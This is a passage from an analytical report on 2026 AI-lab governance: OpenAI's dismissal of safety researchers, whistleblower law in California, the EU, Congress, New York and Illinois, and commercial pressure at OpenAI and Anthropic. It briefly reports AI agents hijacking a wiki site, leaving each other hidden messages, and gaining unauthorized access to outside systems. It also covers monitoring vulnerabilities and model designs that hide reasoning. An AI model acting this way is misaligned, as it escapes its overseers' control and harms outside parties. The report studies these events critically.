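Wang's case should be the easiest to check. She wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as its reason for firing her. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The letter says the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI should have the IT requests, the access logs and her message to the executive. The logs could not prove that she opened the email by accident, but they would support her account better if they showed one opened message rather than dozens.

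Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him which messages were at issue, and that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak and colleagues add that the company made up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. His messages and any instructions he received at the time would help settle this. OpenAI's case would be strong if he sent material after a manager told him not to, and weak if it wrote the rule later. METR must have many of the messages, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

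Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. He had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor, which would have been hard to do without talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this work with directors and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The directors and executives could confirm that they supported the project, but that would not establish whether they had approved what he shared. The documents themselves might show this.

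All three denied being the source for The Information's article. They said they did not know who was, and that the article had damaged their work on limits across companies. The source may never be known, since journalists rarely reveal their sources. The three also mentioned a rumor about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised it with them. Their letter came out two weeks before the report about Signal, so it does not respond to that report.

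Even if all these records were public, they might not show OpenAI's motive. A company can fire someone for a real violation that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who used Signal or shared similar material but had not publicly called for caution. All three had posted on X in September about safety or pacing, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. But hundreds of their colleagues had signed a letter on the same subject, and OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing. That counts against the idea that it was punishing everyone who raised concerns, though it could still have had a narrower aim, such as discouraging staff from talking freely to outside evaluators.

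OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would probably be fired for leaks more often even if OpenAI enforced its confidentiality rules evenly. The five dismissals look like a pattern, but they may not show that OpenAI singles out safety researchers. Knowing how many people it has fired from other teams for leaking would help settle this.

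Representative Greg Casar wrote that it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Nolan was more cautious, because nobody outside OpenAI had established what the three people it fired had shared or whether it concerned any of the company's incidents. If they had only told an outsider how a model works, that would not necessarily make them whistleblowers.

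The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The committee can demand reports from management, so it could examine the evidence itself or hire an outside investigator. The company's known replies in October came from a spokesperson, an unnamed research leader and its X account. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals. That inquiry concerns cybersecurity incidents, but it might produce some of the same records.

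### The effect on people who stayed

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI's research leader replied in an internal memo that the company had always encouraged people to raise concerns and did not fire anyone for it.

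Both could be right, because people may be afraid of something the company never intended. OpenAI's vague explanation probably made this worse. If it had said that an employee sent a particular kind of document to an unapproved person, everyone else would know what to avoid. Instead, cautious employees may avoid outside evaluators altogether. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons to say little, but it could have published clear rules for future contacts, as the researchers asked, without discussing the three cases.

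The employees OpenAI had just fired are not neutral about the mood there, and they were relying on what former colleagues told them. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, especially if OpenAI had earlier results to compare it with. The number of reports to its whistleblower hotline before and after October would also be better evidence, although a fall could mean either that employees were afraid or that they had fewer problems to report. Outside evaluators could also say whether OpenAI's staff had become less willing to answer their questions.

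Fear of this kind would discourage some forms of protest more than others. Staff can still safely sign a letter that the chief scientist has also signed. Telling an evaluator privately that a test was badly designed is riskier, but probably more useful for finding out whether a particular model is dangerous.

### The requests about auditors and monitoring

On September 12, five days after Coxon's resignation, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment. NPR described Altman's promise as a response to safety concerns, so the public warnings may have contributed to it. The promise mattered because METR and Redwood Research had only had six days inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

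In their letter, the researchers first asked OpenAI to keep this promise and not use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR's access. In the memo, the research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations. By October 23 OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors and had not given a date, EconoTimes reported. The contracts will be better evidence than the memo. If METR can stay for months, speak to staff in private and publish its conclusions without the company's approval, the researchers' fear will have been mistaken.

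An earlier project suggests that auditors can find flaws in a developer's internal checks. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR had not checked this.

The researchers' second request was the boldest known to have come from staff or former staff in these months. They wrote that as long as AI companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. Unlike the July request, this would require OpenAI to give something up, because a design that hides more of a model's reasoning may also make it perform better. Free Press Journal describes Astra's reported design this way. OpenAI said it agreed with the "ethos" of preserving monitorability, which is not a promise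 to reject such designs. The three had been free to argue for this inside the company, but they made the demand publicly only after losing their jobs.

### Danger, publicity and safety in numbers

Employees also protest about less dangerous matters. In February 2026, a researcher quit OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users, the radio station KFGO reported. KFGO also reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed its plan to release AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". At least two employees had reportedly left earlier because the company was reluctant to publish unflattering economic research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

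| Action | Subject | People who acted | Demand on their employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Altman's dismissal | 747 | Directors resign, Altman returns |
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Freedom to warn about AI risks | 13, six of them anonymous | Four changes to company rules |
| Resignation from OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | One | None reported |
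| Opposition inside OpenAI, by February 2026 | AI erotica | One, whom OpenAI dismissed for a disputed reason | Not to release it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated AI research | More than 1,300 | None |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Racing to superintelligence | One, with two colleagues in public agreement | None reported |
| Letter after OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Auditors and monitoring | Three former employees | Admit auditors, keep models monitorable, clarify the rules |

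The number of people who protested did not depend on danger alone. OpenAI's staff made their most forceful collective demand in a 2023 letter about who should run the company. About twice as many of them signed it as signed the 2026 letter, although the company had grown a great deal in between. Most of the people who protested about the risk of catastrophe in 2026 either asked nothing of their employer or had already left.

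Danger still explains part of what happened. Marks cited the summer's hacks in his post, and Robinson gave OpenAI's loss of control over its AI as an example in his essay. Warnings about catastrophe also drew far more people in 2026 than in 2024.

But the danger and the publicity grew at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The most useful cases are incidents that employees knew about before the public did. Nolan wrote in her October article that OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had found out. No employee is known to have told the public during that time. Some may have objected internally, or thought the incident too minor to risk their jobs over. Even so, the open protests came after the incidents were in the news, which suggests that publicity did more than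 danger to bring people forward. Many employees may also have first learned from the news what their own company's agents had done.

Safety in numbers best explains the July letter. The letter carried executives' names and had the official support of two companies, so signing it posed little risk to an ordinary employee. Safety in numbers can't explain Coxon or Robinson, who each acted alone, and it only partly explains Hubinger and Marks, who spoke up after a colleague did. In Bergemann and Aven's terms, Hubinger and Marks could expect some of their group to stand by them.

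A letter asking OpenAI to halt a particular training run, signed by employees but no executives, would better test whether employees act as a check. Staff had a good occasion to write one on August 28, when the company began training its more powerful successor to Astra, but no such letter is publicly known.

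## Whistleblower laws that protect warnings about catastrophe

Whistleblower law would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who went to the press to oppose the training run that began on August 28. California law might have protected the same person if they worked on safety and had told the state's attorney general that the run could kill 60 people. It would also have protected a complaint that OpenAI had published a safety report late.

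As the 2024 right-to-warn letter complained, most American whistleblower laws protect private employees only when they report a broken law. Legislators have since tried to take danger into account. California set a minimum size of harm, while a bill before Congress would use a lower and vaguer standard, "substantial and specific danger." The European approach is roughly to protect any report of a violation to the authorities, but usually to require more before protecting someone who goes public.

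### What California protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim but does not have to be right.

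A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

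This threshold is high for a whistleblower law but low by the industry's own standards. In OpenAI's framework, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the law could protect an employee who warns about a danger that the framework does not count as severe. The law's other limits may exclude more warnings than the threshold does. For example, a warning that a chatbot had contributed to 60 suicides over a year would not qualify, because the deaths would not come from one incident.

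Only a "covered employee" can make a protected danger report. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model. Most safety researchers would probably qualify. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at Anthropic and was not on a safety team, might not have qualified. Contractors do not qualify because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

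Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. According to METR's (2026) comparison of the main AI safety laws, it protects all employees based in the state when they report a violation of any state or federal statute, including SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting a violation, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

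Covered employees can make either kind of report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists, the public and outside evaluators. It would not obviously help someone like Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This could help a board that otherwise hears mostly from the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, so a worried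 employee's report, if shared only quarterly, could have reached the directors after the release. The law also refers only to the developer's own directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, sits on the nonprofit's board instead, so the company might not have to show him the reports.

SB 53's strongest protections apply in court. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation, and OpenAI gave other reasons for its dismissals in 2026. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case is decided, taking into account how the punishment might frighten colleagues. An appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover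 legal fees.

The law also bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making these reports. It does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged from speaking. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law as a whole but welcomed the internal channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights.

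### Small violations that still count

An employee who reports a breach of any of the following duties is protected even if nobody was ever in danger. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a safety report by the day they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. If a company announced that it had finished testing a model for bioweapons skills when it had run only half the test, the statement could break the law even if the model later proved harmless, and an employee could report it.

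The word "materially" excludes trivial errors from the ban, which also does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear how far the ban covers statements made inside a company. The law does not require a statement to be public, but a court might not treat an executive's lie to the board, of the kind OpenAI's former directors alleged, as a statement by the developer.

These rules also turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. METR notes that a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The protection depends on how specific the framework is, because an employee can point to a particular test the company has promised to run but has little to report if the framework is vague. A company can also delete a promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

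OpenAI's overdue review of its *Preparedness Framework* looks like a breach of the annual review duty, but a court might decide that the company's separate compliance document of May 2026 counts as the framework under that duty.

### Europe

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive works through member states' national laws. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act. According to METR, employees have enforceable protection if EU law governs their contracts, which would exclude most staff in San Francisco.

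The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules or is very likely to, but there is no minimum number of victims. The directive protects public disclosure if earlier reports got no adequate response, if the person has reasonable grounds to think there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if going to the authorities would probably fail or bring retaliation.

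OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have also agreed not to retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks, and to inform workers every year about their whistleblower policies. The code applies to harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it may cover some dangers that SB 53 leaves out.

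The European AI Office oversees these rules for advanced models and has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It also has an online tool for whistleblowers. No employee of an AI developer is publicly known to have used the directive.

### The bill in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), proposed in the U.S. Congress by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or managers with authority to act. The bill covers violations of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, and sets no minimum amount of harm for those lapses.

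An employee who won their case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation. A company could not make staff waive these rights or take disputes to private arbitration first. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill does not explicitly mention shares. That is a serious gap, because Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares, not his pay.

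Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording on failing to respond appropriately, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to even a cosmetic response. They also note that the bill does not protect outside evaluators who test a model under an agreement between their organization and the model's developer.

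The bill has not become law. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, listed no action on it between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026, although 22 groups had urged the chairman of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress is not known to have enacted the amendment.

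### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act contains no employee protection of its own. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no section on whistleblowers and gives individuals no right to sue over violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also concludes that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely". Summaries sometimes suggest otherwise. METR, for instance, lists the act's obligations as the same as California's apart from a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

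Legislators removed the original bill's protections for employees and contractors. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

Bores had a good argument, because New York's general law protects private employees, including independent contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that there is a substantial danger, according to the Central New York Business Journal. An engineer in New York may therefore have broader protection for warning about a dangerous model than a safety researcher in California. But New York engineers lack SB 53's anonymous channel and its quarterly reports to directors. Most of the major developers are also in California, where New York's law is of little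 use to staff.

Illinois followed California more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, as California's SB 53 already does, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these as going beyond California's approach. The more important difference may be a change to Illinois' general whistleblower law. The change bars retaliation for disclosing any violation of SB 315 in good faith and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it might protect someone who goes to the press.

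### Three reports under each law

Three hypothetical cases show how these laws work. In each, an employee of a large developer learns something, has reasonable grounds to believe it, and reports it to a government body that the law recognizes.

1. The company releases a frontier model and publishes its safety report three weeks late.
2. Managers skip a biology test on a model that earlier scored just below a capability threshold.
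3. The company releases a model after testers have shown that it can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen and that its safeguards do not stop this.

| Law | Late safety report | Skipped test | Known route to mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, safety staff | Yes | Yes, if the framework required the test | Yes |
| California, other employees | Yes | Yes, if the framework required the test | Only if the company also broke a law |
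| EU directive | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Federal bill, if enacted | No, unless the delay broke federal law | Uncertain | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| New York's general labor law | From 2027 | From 2027, if the framework required the test | Yes |
| Illinois, safety staff | Once the duty to publish applies | From 2028, if the framework required the test | From 2027 |

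The late report is the least dangerous case, but it is the one in which California protects employees most reliably. The employee needs to know only the release date, the publication date and that the model was large enough for the law to apply. Under the federal bill, the same person would have no protection unless the delay broke a federal rule, because the bill does not cover violations of state law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to change that. In the EU, protection depends on whether missing the deadline breaks the AI Act itself or only the voluntary code that companies use to show they comply with it.

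Protection is harder to get for reporting the skipped test. In California and Illinois, an employee on the safety staff could make a danger report instead, and New York protects anyone who reasonably fears a substantial danger. But the skipped test would have shown how dangerous the model was, so without it the employee may have little evidence of danger beyond the earlier score. They have a stronger case if the company's framework promised the test. For example, an OpenAI employee who objected when the company did not run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna would have needed a sentence in the framework requiring those tests.

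In the pathogen case, a safety researcher in California has strong protection, but an engineer on another team who finds the same flaw may have none, because releasing a dangerous model is not in itself illegal there. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that frontier models do not have to meet any substantive safety standard before release. The engineer could still report the company for breaking its framework or misleading the public about the risk, and it may well have done one of these. But if the company had honestly disclosed the danger and followed a weak framework, the engineer would have no violation to report and so no protection for warning about the pathogen, even though California would protect the same engineer for complaining about a late report.

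### For and against a high threshold

A high threshold has advantages. A danger report lets an employee give the government confidential information about a company that may have broken no law. AI developers have valuable secrets, and safety researchers often disagree about tests and evidence. If the law protected reports about every such disagreement, officials could receive more reports than they could investigate and might miss the important ones.

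California's remedies are strong, which is another reason to limit who can use them. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could raise a minor safety concern and then make the company prove, to a demanding standard, that the firing was unrelated. This is harder if the concern must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

California's threshold excludes only warnings about dangers that no rule covers. It does not exclude trivial claims, because an employee can still report a minor breach of the transparency rules. Experience with a lower standard is also fairly reassuring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose substantial and specific dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. But the standard could cause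 more trouble at AI companies, which, unlike government agencies, have competitors trying to copy their models.

The main argument against the threshold is that it makes employees estimate how likely and how large a disaster would be before they speak. A biologist might be sure that a model gives dangerous advice but not know whether an attack would hurt 30 people or 3,000, because that depends on the attacker, the place and the medical response. The biologist needs only reasonable cause, but a judge would decide months later, after the biologist had lost their job, whether they had it. Challenger carried seven people, so a threshold of 50 casualties would have excluded Roger Boisjoly's warning unless he could show a billion dollars in damage.

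Early warnings have the least legal protection. When OpenAI staff noticed agents leaving each other messages in May 2026, nobody could reasonably have claimed that this would injure 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and told the government.

SB 53 did not cover the breach itself, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this omission a mistake. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, but these generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer can also count if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The threshold therefore kept a serious warning sign out of the state's reporting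 system and made it harder for employees to raise.

A law that protects reports of danger only when the danger exceeds a high threshold also does not help employees with smaller worries. Judging by research on other workplaces, these employees are probably the most likely to stay quiet.

A high threshold makes more sense for public disclosures than for private ones. A mistaken article could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but a manager loses only an hour or two to a mistaken warning. Yet under SB 53, a safety researcher who tells their manager about a danger has to meet the same threshold as one who goes to the attorney general. The EU's directive handles this better because it sets no minimum level of danger for reports inside a company or to the authorities, but it still requires a breach of the rules.

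### Use so far

No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower protections, and no court is known to have ruled on them. This is weak evidence of how many people have reported something, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes California as still beginning to implement the law and argues that the state needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

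On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations by November 16 on expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent checks and kill switches. Moses does not list whistleblower protection among the topics.

The federal government could also weaken the law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed the draft without strong whistleblower protections, employees could lose their right to report dangers.

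Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will be most useful if it counts danger reports and violation reports separately. Even then, a low number of danger reports could mean that employees saw few grave dangers, or that they saw some but weren't confident enough to call them catastrophic.

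## Whether commercial pressure rises with the safety stakes

A whistleblower law can protect an employee who warns that a model is dangerous, but someone at the company still has to accept the commercial cost of acting on the warning. If that cost grows as fast as the danger, a safety team could push much harder over a dangerous model than over a late report and still be no more likely to succeed. The sums at stake have grown. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three years later, investors valued Anthropic at $1.6 trillion.

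### When danger and revenue come from the same ability

Finding flaws in a company's software takes much the same skill from a model whether a programmer or a criminal is using it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its hacking ability, and customers pay for the programming ability that comes with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing for investors before its share sale, counts Astra's quality among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

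Commercial pressure and safety stakes overlap most in automated research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic can hardly succeed commercially without approaching its own threshold for automated research.

Developers also commit much of the money before they know how dangerous the next model will be. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. Some of this spending is for serving customers rather than training models. But to meet these commitments, the company needs customers to keep buying, and they will probably want better models.

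Anthropic acknowledged the conflict between commercial pressure and safety. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

### When caution is cheap or a disaster is expensive

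A model can sometimes become much more dangerous while caution still costs its developer only modest revenue. Few customers need help with a deadly pathogen, so blocking such requests loses little revenue, although the filters may also annoy some legitimate biologists. Even hacking ability can be partly separated from the product. OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers and released the rest of the model.

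Restricting users does not stop a model from attacking outsiders during its own training or testing, which was the problem in the summer of 2026. Better isolation helps, but if it isn't ready, the developer has to delay the training or testing.

A disaster would also hurt investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned them the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want strong internal checks. But they can lose only what they invested, so once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm falls entirely on other people.

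Smaller incidents don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and it still sold its shares above the planned price range. The price might have been higher without these incidents, but executives could reasonably conclude that investors will tolerate a few of them.

Anthropic has also accepted a commercial loss over how people use its models. It refused to let the US government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic told investors that it could lose other customers over the dispute too. Also that February, it withdrew its pledge to pause training, and a company may find it harder to fall behind every rival than to refuse one customer's demands.

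### Valuations and capability thresholds

The table lists each company's valuation beside the highest danger level it had acknowledged at the time. Most valuations come from funding rounds or private share sales.

| Date | OpenAI's valuation | OpenAI's highest level | Anthropic's valuation | Anthropic's highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $86 billion | None published | About $18 billion, in talks | Below ASL-3 |
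| October 2024 | $157 billion | Medium | No new price | Below ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | Medium | $61.5 billion | Below ASL-3 |
| September and October 2025 | $500 billion | High in biology | $183 billion | ASL-3 |
| March to May 2026 | $852 billion | High in biology and cybersecurity | $965 billion | ASL-3 |
| By December 2026 | No new price | Critical in cybersecurity | $1.6 trillion on November 20 | Automated research, as Anthropic told investors |

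CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives the $852 billion figure, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the $965 billion one.

Both companies became more valuable as their models became more dangerous, but that does not prove a link. Revenue, staff numbers and computing power also rose over these years, and any of them would match the danger levels about as well as valuation does. Valuations and danger levels also did not always rise together. OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled between October 2024 and March 2025 while its highest level stayed at Medium, and Anthropic's rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026 while its level stayed at ASL-3. The companies also set the levels themselves and have changed the definitions.

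A valuation is also a poor measure of what a company would lose by delaying one model, because it reflects what investors expect from the whole business over many years. Revenue figures for each model would be more useful, because they could show whether the riskiest models earn the most, but neither company publishes them.

### The share offerings

Anthropic gave regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed it publicly on October 26. In September it was reportedly aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At the final price of $83 a share, its valuation was about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that staff have a right to but do not yet own.

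The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly lifting the valuation above $2 trillion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Cameron puts the valuation at $1.27 trillion by the end of the day, but that figure apparently leaves out the extra shares. With them included, as in the other figures, it would be about $1.75 trillion. The shares fell again the next day, to $88.91, leaving the company worth $1.6 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

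*OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, about a week after Anthropic. OpenAI is reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion but does not plan to list until 2027. Its executives must therefore make decisions about dangerous models while preparing to sell the company's shares, as Anthropic's did during their summer pause.

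Going public gave Anthropic more shareholders to satisfy, but also enough money to be patient. The company received $91.6 billion from the offering, and chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares. Mowshowitz puts the cash it already had at $131 billion. These sums total more than three times the $70 billion it has committed to spend on computing power and infrastructure over the next 12 months.

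On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Public shareholders evidently did not prevent the pause. But announcing it two weeks earlier could have lowered the offering price, so the later timing reduced the financial risk. Nobody outside the company knows when he made the decision.

### What staff stand to lose

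Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Cameron reported that staff held options to buy roughly 1.8 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, plus other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the offer price, these holdings were worth close to $250 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the average stake at more than $40 million. Early employees hold far more than recent ones.

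An 8.5% fall in the share price, like the one on the second day of trading, takes $3.4 million off a $40 million stake. An employee who argues for a long delay could therefore be asking each colleague to give up more than most people earn in a lifetime. This can discourage objections even if nobody threatens retaliation.

On the other hand, employees who have sold some of their shares can object at less financial risk. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, or about $4 million for someone with a $40 million stake, and they soon sold about $25 billion of stock. That puts them in a much better position than OpenAI's employees in 2023, who were still waiting for their share sale. An Anthropic researcher who had made $4 million this way could resign at far less risk than Daniel Kokotajlo took when he left OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away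 80% of their shares, which should weaken their personal interest in the share price, though they would still have fortunes left.

Employees also have a vote in disputes over one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's board seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that gives them a say on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trustees are financially independent, but the people who could settle such a dispute have an average of $40 million at stake.

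### What investors can demand

Until October 2025, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A restructuring that month replaced the cap with ordinary shares. At the time, the nonprofit held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%.

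In theory, investors would have earned nothing more from faster growth once they reached OpenAI's old cap on returns. Most were probably far below the cap, so removing it may have done more to help OpenAI raise money than to change their incentives. Ordinary shares are also much easier to sell on a stock exchange than capped ones.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its powers over the company, and investors did not gain control of safety decisions. But the nonprofit now owns shares worth well over $100 billion, so it gains financially when the company it is responsible for restraining does. The money is for charity, and most people would find it easier to give up a personal fortune than to take a large sum away from medical research. A director could sincerely believe that delaying a model, and so reducing that funding, would do more harm than good.

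Investors can influence a company through contracts before they have any votes. When SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in March 2025, the deal let SoftBank cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The condition concerned corporate structure, not any model, but it shows that a funding agreement can make money depend on a governance decision. There is no public evidence that either company has a contract that penalizes a safety pause.

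Anthropic's new shareholders have little direct power over a board that the founders and the Trust choose. Anthropic warned investors that it might be difficult to replace the directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Directors also have a legal duty to balance profit against the company's public mission and the interests of the people it affects. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which reduces the wealth of staff and makes it more expensive to raise money later.

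### Suppliers and customers

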